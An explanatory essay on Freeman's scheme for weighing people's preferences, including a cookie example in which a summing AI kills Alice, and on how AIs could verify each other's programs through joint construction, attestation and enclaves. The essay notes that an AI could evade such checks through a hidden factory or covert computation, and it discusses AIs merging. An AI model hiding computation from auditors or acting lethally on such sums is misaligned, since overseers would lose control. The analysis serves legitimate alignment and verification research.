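This is a better defence of Freeman's shared range than the one he gave, because it requires only that the AI have no reason to think Ann or Bob feels things more strongly. But Coakley's rule stops applying once there is evidence of a difference, while Freeman's range would stay fixed. If brain research showed that Ann's toothaches hurt twice as much as Bob's, the AI would still record only how a toothache ranks among Ann's other hopes and fears.

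The comparison with string also assumes that wants, like string, have a size before anybody compares them, which Arrow would deny. Coakley suggests that they may not need one, because the overall good could be whatever results from combining the evidence about individuals without bias or incoherence. On that view, there would be no hidden quantity for Freeman's total to mismeasure, and its merit would be that it treats people evenly.

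### Alice, Bob and the cookie

Freeman returned to the subject in the comments on *Secrets of the eliminati*, a LessWrong post in which Yvain (2011) doubted that people have unified preferences. A person may run from a burning building yet never pay to have their body frozen in the hope of later revival. Yvain saw these as different behaviours in different situations, not as the results of a single dislike of death.

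A commenter called Vaniver thought evolutionary psychology already gave reason to doubt any plan to have an AI find out people's preferences and act on them. Freeman replied that preferences are an imperfect but useful abstraction, like his left hand. Blood flows in and out of the hand, skin flakes off it, and its boundary isn't exact, but it is still useful to talk about. Vaniver answered that to serve someone who enjoys food, hates exercise and likes to be admired, the AI would have to ask "which you?" Freeman thought this demanded too much, because the AI doesn't need to understand a person more rigorously than the person does. He argued that somebody torn between eating a lot and being slim couldn't complain if the AI helped with either.

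To compare people, Freeman now fixed both ends of the scale. A person is at 0 if they and everyone close to them die under torture, and at 1 if their every wish is granted. He accepted that this wouldn't work for arbitrary rational agents, but thought humans are alike enough at the extremes.

The zero-one rule puts everyone's preferences on the same scale, from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. One philosophical argument for it doesn't depend on fairness. If being well off is nothing more than having your preferences satisfied, then two people at the bottom of their own rankings both have nothing they want, and neither can have less than the other. The same reasoning applies to two people at the top. Oddly, though, the rule can count someone as worse off than a less imaginative neighbour living the same life, because a person who can imagine greater bliss has a higher maximum,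 and an ordinary life falls further short of it. Critics can take this as a sign that being well off isn't the same as having satisfied preferences.

Vaniver raised a more practical problem, asking how the AI should deal with "real-life utility monsters", people who get their way by caring about everything more than others do and by exploding or sulking when they lose. Freeman answered that on a fixed scale, anyone who cares more about one thing must care less about something else. He said such people would win for a while and eventually lose, which he called "a fine outcome". Vaniver objected that a utility monster might rate life without one wanted thing at 0.1, while a normal person would rate it at 0.9999.

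Freeman responded to the challenge with an example. Alice is so fixated on a cookie that life without it is worth 0.1 to her and death is worth 0.05. Bob is normal, except that he dislikes Alice.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the cookie | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Bob gets the cookie | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| No cookie, and Alice lives | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| No cookie, and the AI kills Alice | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

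If there is a cookie, Alice gets it, so she benefits from being a utility monster. If there isn't one, the AI kills her because Bob finds her irritating. The cookie "ate up so much of her utility range" that little was left for staying alive. The AI would also gamble with her life, because an even chance of death or a cookie is worth 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.525 to Alice, while living without a cookie is worth only 0.1. Freeman noted that this last problem comes from Alice's own utilities, not from comparing hers with other people's.

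He took the example to show that, on a fixed scale, utility monsters lose something in return for what they gain. The example shows this only because Bob's numbers are strange too. Bob gains 0.1 from Alice's death, a tenth of the distance between universal torture and getting everything. If a normal person loses only 0.0001 by missing out on a cookie, as Vaniver suggested, they might gain about the same from being rid of an irritating neighbour. More than 500 people would then have to want Alice gone to outweigh the 0.05 she loses by dying. Among ordinary people, she could therefore keep getting cookies for a long time without losing anything in return.

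### Why Vaniver was not satisfied

Vaniver next suggested that Alice might care only about getting her way, not about cookies. She would throw a tantrum to get the whole cookie if the AI asked her and Bob how to divide it, but if the AI offered to bake each of them a cookie, both would go away happy without noticing that they got only half of the dough. Her wants would then depend on how the AI presents the choice, so it would have no fixed number to look up before deciding. Vaniver expected a Friendly AI to engage in "want curation", encouraging wants that it can easily satisfy.

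Freeman's design allows a partial answer that he did not give. A goal of winning contests explains Alice's behaviour in both situations, so the AI could attribute that goal to her and avoid setting up contests. But this works only if a stable goal lies behind her shifting behaviour, and Yvain's post gives reason to doubt that one does.

The design also has some defence against people who merely act like utility monsters. Alice's numbers imply that she would accept odds of 18 to 1 in favour of dying for the chance of a cookie, a bet that hardly anybody who shouts about cookies would take. An AI with a long record of how somebody behaves under risk should therefore prefer the explanation that they shout because shouting works. Vaniver observed that utility monsters tend to seem self-destructive, because they "gamble farther and harder" than other people.

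Freeman and Vaniver also disagreed about status, which Vaniver called possibly the source of all human striving. Vaniver asked whether the AI would have to give everyone exactly the same status if people hate losing more than they like winning. Freeman said no, because lowering Alice's status to raise Bob's would hurt her more than it helped him, so the AI would leave both where they are and stay out of status battles. This would preserve whatever ranking exists when the AI starts running, however unfair it is. It is also hard to see how an AI that gives people cures and comforts could avoid changing their relative status.

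Vaniver kept asking how anyone could add two people's utilities. Freeman replied, "They are numbers. Add them." Another commenter pointed out that the air pressure in a room and the price of silver are numbers too, but adding them requires a conversion factor. Freeman objected, fairly, that he had supplied one by fixing the two ends of the scale, but he had not shown that it was the right one. By then he had lost patience with Vaniver for changing the topic, and he left the discussion.

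### Alice under the 2007 rule

Freeman's example uses a plain sum, in which gains and losses count equally. His 2007 rule would have multiplied Alice's losses by the respect coefficient. The following calculation, which is not Freeman's, applies that rule to his numbers, with the compassion coefficient set to 1 and gains and losses measured against what would happen if the AI did nothing.

| Action | Change for Alice | Change for Bob | Plain sum | Score at ratio 10 | Goes ahead while the ratio is below |
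|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Alice | −0.05 | +0.1 | +0.05 | −0.4 | 2 |
| Take Bob's cookie and give it to Alice | +0.9 | −0.2 | +0.7 | −1.1 | 4.5 |
| Gamble Alice's life for a cookie | even chance of −0.05 or +0.9 | 0 | +0.425 | +0.2 | 18 |

Once the ratio exceeds 2, Alice's loss of 0.05 outweighs Bob's gain of 0.1, and the AI lets her live. At Freeman's guess of 10, the AI would neither kill Alice for Bob's sake alone nor take Bob's cookie to give to her. It would still give her any spare cookie first, because doing so takes nothing from anyone. But if six people disliked her as much as Bob does, the AI would kill her, because their total gain of 0.6 would exceed her weighted loss of 0.5.

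The gamble goes ahead even at a ratio of 10. A respect coefficient can protect Alice from Bob but can do little about a mistaken estimate of what she wants.

### Heaven, Hell and apples

A bounded scale also affects how the AI handles Pascal's wager. The Overcoming Bias post *Life after death for Pascal's Wager?* extends the wager to any agent that maximises expected utility and has some chance of an infinite reward. Another post, *Pascal's Mugging*, raises the same difficulty with a finite number so large that it hardly shrinks when multiplied by a fraction with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters. An agent with no upper limit on its utilities could spend its whole existence pursuing such unlikely rewards.

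On a scale with a maximum of 1,023, a one-in-a-million chance of moving somebody from Hell to Heaven is worth at most about 0.001. The smallest difference the scale can record between two apples is 1, so a certain gain of that size outweighs the chance of Heaven unless that chance is at least 1 in 1,023.

But fitting Heaven and Hell into the range leaves less room for everything else. Suppose a believer cares a million times more about eternity than about anything on Earth. If Hell is 0 and Heaven is 1023, all her earthly wants together span about a thousandth of a point, too little to register in whole numbers. The AI would treat a good apple and a rotten one as equally valuable to her, and whenever she and an atheist wanted the same apple, the atheist would get it. She is in Alice's position, with salvation in place of the cookie. The AI could base its purchases on either apples or the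 afterlife, depending on how strongly people believe and the probability the AI assigns to Heaven. Freeman admitted in the paper that in such a case "the outcome seems difficult to predict".

McCluskey didn't think this unpredictability was evidence of a fault. He trusted a rational AI over people on the wager because people have a poor record with very small probabilities and with things they can't easily observe, such as Heaven. His argument has some merit, since people can't easily tell a right answer from a wrong one without a sound solution to the wager. According to the Overcoming Bias post, Amanda Montgomery, who was studying infinite values at New York University, thought nobody had found one.

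McCluskey's reply doesn't address how the code affects the answer. With 30 bits instead of ten, the maximum utility would be about 1.07 billion, and a chance of Heaven as small as one in a billion could outweigh the smallest difference between two apples. The believer's earthly wants would also reappear, with about a thousand points between them. The programmer who sets the number of bits would therefore be deciding how much the believer's religion counts against her earthly wants.

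## Freeman and the question of how one AI could trust another's program

The AI in Freeman's paper decides by itself how to weigh Ann's wants against Bob's. Two AIs with different goals would have nobody to weigh their wants for them, so they would have to make deals, and each would need a reason to believe the other would keep its side. Wei Dai therefore asked SL4 how superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any person) could prove to each other what programs they run. Wei Dai (2009) quotes the answer in *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* and credits it to Freeman.

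In Freeman's answer, an AI, A, agrees to let a new machine replace it. A and another AI, B, watch the new machine being built, so both see that it runs the program A has promised to run. A then shuts down and "gives all of its resources" to its replacement. Wei Dai later named the technique "secure joint construction", and about ten years after that a LessWrong commenter still credited Freeman and Dai with the idea.

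### Why it matters what the other side runs

The standard test case is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. In this table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by defecting, whether B cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same is true of B, so two strangers who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

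Players that are programs and can read each other's code have another option. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of a program equilibrium, a set of programs in which no player would gain by changing only their own. For example, A and B could both run a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Each then gets 3. If A switches to any other program, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Cooperation is not guaranteed, however, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Nobody can get more than 1 against a program that always defects.

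All this assumes that the program B reads is the one A runs. Yudkowsky had written that he would cooperate with a "paperclipper", an AI that wants only paperclips, if and only if he expected it to cooperate if and only if he did. Wei Dai pointed out that the paperclipper would want to make him believe this and then defect. Yudkowsky would have to check, and if checking used more resources than cooperation could gain him, there would be no deal. With the payoffs above, cooperation raises each player's payoff from 1 to 3, so checking isn't worthwhile if it uses up more than 2 for either player. Rebuilding an entire AI would surely take a lot of resources, so Wei Dai thought even superintelligences might cooperate this way only when the stakes were high, and he asked for a method that took fewer resources.

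### Cheaper evidence

A commenter called saturn suggested looking at how the other player had behaved before. Suppose both sides defected in 87% of an opponent's past games, both cooperated in 12%, and only one cooperated in 1%. If the opponent was the one who cooperated in half of those mixed games, it cooperated in 96% of the games in which the other player cooperated and in fewer than 1% of the games in which the other player defected. Based on those frequencies, cooperating is worth about 2.9 and defecting about 1.0.

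Wei Dai replied that the record doesn't show why the opponent cooperated. The opponent may really cooperate with those who do the same, or it may only want others to think so. An opponent of the second kind would defect in the first game whose result would stay secret, which is also when a potential partner most needs to know which kind it is.

Another commenter, loqi, questioned whether verification had to be so expensive. An AI might already run on hardware capable of remote attestation, in which a tamper-resistant chip signs a statement of what software the machine is running. The AI would then pay for the hardware only once, however many others it dealt with. If the hardware cost 50 and the AI used it in 100 games, the cost per game would be 0.5, well below the gain of 2. As an example, loqi cited RPOW, a system by the cryptographer Hal Finney. Finney wrote in the thread that he was interested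 in trusted computing partly as a "prelude or prototype" for the problems that would arise once minds could prove things about their source code to one another.

Attestation requires trusting the chip and its maker instead of the AI. That may be good enough for a company renting computers. Two superintelligences would have more reason to watch the chip being made, as in Freeman's procedure, because either might be able to tamper with it.

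### Deducing the program from physics

A LessWrong commenter proposed a way to avoid inspection. A powerful enough AI might work out the laws of physics and the initial conditions of the universe, simulate everything up to the other AI's creation, and read the program from the simulation.

One objection was that such a simulation wouldn't tell the AI where in the universe it was. The AI would find every place that matched its observations, and its neighbours might differ from one place to another. The simulation would only help it draw the best conclusions from the evidence it already had. Another commenter objected that quantum mechanics appears to allow truly random events, so the same starting conditions can lead to many histories. If the other AI's design depended on just 40 random events with two outcomes each, there would be about a trillion histories to tell apart.

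The proposer granted the first objection and said the idea assumed a universe in which superintelligent AIs would "naturally" have enough evidence to infer one another's programs. The proposer thought this quite plausible but far from certain. An AI could rule out many histories by observing its surroundings, since most would contain the wrong stars or machines. Histories in which the other AI had behaved identically so far but intended to cheat would be hard to rule out, and those are the ones that matter in a prisoner's dilemma.

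### What the watchers could miss

Joint construction doesn't require a theory of the whole universe, but B must know a good deal about A. If the old A keeps a hidden factory, A can break the agreement while the new machine honours it, and so can any other machine with some loyalty to A. B can watch the new machine to confirm that it is running the agreed program, but this doesn't rule out A having another program running elsewhere.

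A suggestion on LessWrong about auditing in general was to use up the other side's spare computing power. If A has 100 units and the agreed program needs 70, B can demand that A spend the other 30 on puzzles that are hard to solve and easy to check. B still has to know that A has 100 units. A might also have found a faster way to run the program or solve the puzzles, and could use the time it saved to plot.

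A and B also have to settle who goes first. If A rebuilds itself to cooperate and B then refuses to do the same, A has committed itself and gained nothing in return. Wei Dai's solution was to write the new program so that it cooperates only after both sides have handed over their resources. Until then, it does whatever the AI it replaced would have done.

### From rebuilding one AI to merging two

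Freeman's procedure rebuilds one AI. If B also shuts down and gives its resources to the new machine, the same technique merges the two. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) had already compared AIs with companies that want to cooperate. Companies can trade, which requires bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which avoids some of that work but requires keeping managers in line. AIs could avoid the ongoing need to supervise managers by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their two utility functions. They would need to check the new AI only during construction, which seemed to Wei Dai "much easier" than finding out what program an existing AI runs. If so, any society of AIs might end up merging into one.

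The average needs weights, so the problem of adding up different utilities returns in an easier form. Freeman's AI needs a scale that is fair to people who never agreed to it, whereas two merging AIs only need weights they will both accept. Neither will accept a merger that leaves it worse off than staying separate.

Suppose A alone would get 6 and B alone would get 4, while the merged AI would have 12 to divide between their goals. If it gives A's utility a weight of 0.6 and B's 0.4, it maximises the weighted average by devoting all 12 to A's goals, so B would do better to refuse the merger. With equal weights, every division scores the same. A LessWrong commenter proposed that the AIs bargain over the odds of different weights, then draw lots. If A has a 7 in 12 chance of getting the larger weight, A can expect 7 and B can expect 5, so both have a reason to merge. Wei Dai came to prefer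 cooperative game theory, which studies deals the parties can enforce, because its solutions give every AI enough reason to join.

### The formal version

Some readers found all this too vague to trust. In a discussion of "Freaky Fairness", a LessWrong scheme for turning any game into one with enforceable deals, one of them asked for a model that somebody could program in Python. Wei Dai supplied one with three steps:

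1. Each player submits a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct program it receives.
2. Each player chooses whether to transfer its resources to the machine running its program. If it does, the machine makes that player's moves from then on.
3. The machines, and any players who kept their resources, play the prisoner's dilemma.

Let the common program cooperate if every player submitted it and transferred, and defect otherwise. If A submits this program and transfers, B has these options:

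| What B does | What A's machine does | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Submits the common program and transfers | Cooperates | 3 |
| Submits the common program but keeps its resources | Defects | At most 1 |
| Submits another program and transfers | Defects | At most 1 |
| Submits another program and keeps its resources | Defects | At most 1 |

B does best by joining, and by the same reasoning so does A, which makes joining an equilibrium. Once both have submitted the common program, the transfer carries no risk either, because if B transfers and A doesn't, the machine defects on B's behalf, just as B would have done.

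As in Tennenholtz's game, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because B gains nothing by joining if A stays out and defects. The model also assumes a service that builds the machines honestly. In Freeman's proposal, the two AIs had to make sure of that themselves by watching the construction. Wei Dai's model proves that joint construction would support cooperation if it worked, but not that two suspicious AIs could carry it out.

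### Why both sides must consent to the proof

A commenter in the same discussion noticed that if an AI can prove its program too easily, whichever AI commits first can exploit the other. Suppose A can prove its program to B whether or not B wants to know. A rewrites itself to defect 60% of the time and cooperate the other 40% if B always cooperates, and to always defect otherwise. B gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 by giving in and at most 1 by refusing, so it gives in. A gets 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6, which is more than the 3 it would get if both always cooperated.

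According to one reply, this works only against an AI that follows causal decision theory, meaning it picks the action with the best consequences given what others have already done. Two selfish AIs of this kind might each commit to an unfair deal, and both would end up with 1. An AI known to refuse unfair deals, even when refusing leaves it worse off, would give others no reason to commit to one. But others would have to know that it refuses such deals, and any AI would want that reputation whether or not it deserved it.

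The commenter's own remedy was a proof that needs both sides' consent. One example would be a trustworthy device that takes a program from A and a program from B, and reports success to both only if the two are identical and A really runs that program. B can refuse by submitting a different program, and A then cannot show B its unfair commitment. Joint construction works in much the same way, because B has to agree to come and watch. A simulation of the universe lacks this safeguard, because if B could learn A's program that way, A could adopt an unfair one, expecting B to find out.

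Even with consent, a smaller problem remains because a message can get lost. If A learns that the proof succeeded but B doesn't, A may cooperate while B defects, and a dishonest player could cause this by blocking the message. One proposed fix was for the two programs to exchange a long series of ones and zeros over a channel that their owners could cut but not read. Each program would trust the other only after receiving a set number of ones. To cheat, an owner would have to cut the channel after one program had received that many ones but before the other had, and the chance of guessing that moment shrinks as the required number grows. A merged AI avoids the problem because a single machine makes both moves.

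### Later work

Tennenholtz-style programs that look for an exact copy of themselves are fragile, since one extra space is enough to make both defect. In 2014, researchers published a sturdier design, a program that cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs can cooperate without getting stuck waiting for each other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here, the statement is "both programs cooperate". If there were a proof of it, each program would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true. So, by the theorem, there is a proof, and with enough time to search, both programs find it and cooperate, even if their code is quite different. They defect against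 a program that always defects, because there is no proof that it will cooperate.

Researchers now call the field open-source game theory. They have found designs that look certain to defect against each other but cooperate, and others that do the reverse. These results assume that each side can see the program the other really runs, so they don't replace Freeman's procedure or any other way to make that true.

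People who want companies or governments to check one another's AI systems now face a version of Freeman's problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) includes mutual verification of hardware and code in the design of secure enclosures for AI hardware. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes tests that use an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. An enclave ordinarily protects one user from the company that runs the machine, but it can also protect two users from each other if they agree in advance on open-source code for it to run. The agreed code resembles the common program in Wei Dai's model, with the enclave in place of the construction service. Both users have to trust the hardware.

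A design by Cankaya, described in the LessWrong post *If you can't trust then verify*, reduces the amount of shared hardware that anyone has to trust. Data enters a building on a fibre-optic cable, and a splitter with no electronics sends the same light to both parties, who process the data on separate computers. Another splitter lets both see what leaves. Each party can therefore check the traffic without connecting its electronics to the other's. Like Freeman's procedure, the design covers only the machines that both sides know about, so a party could still run whatever it liked in a secret data centre.
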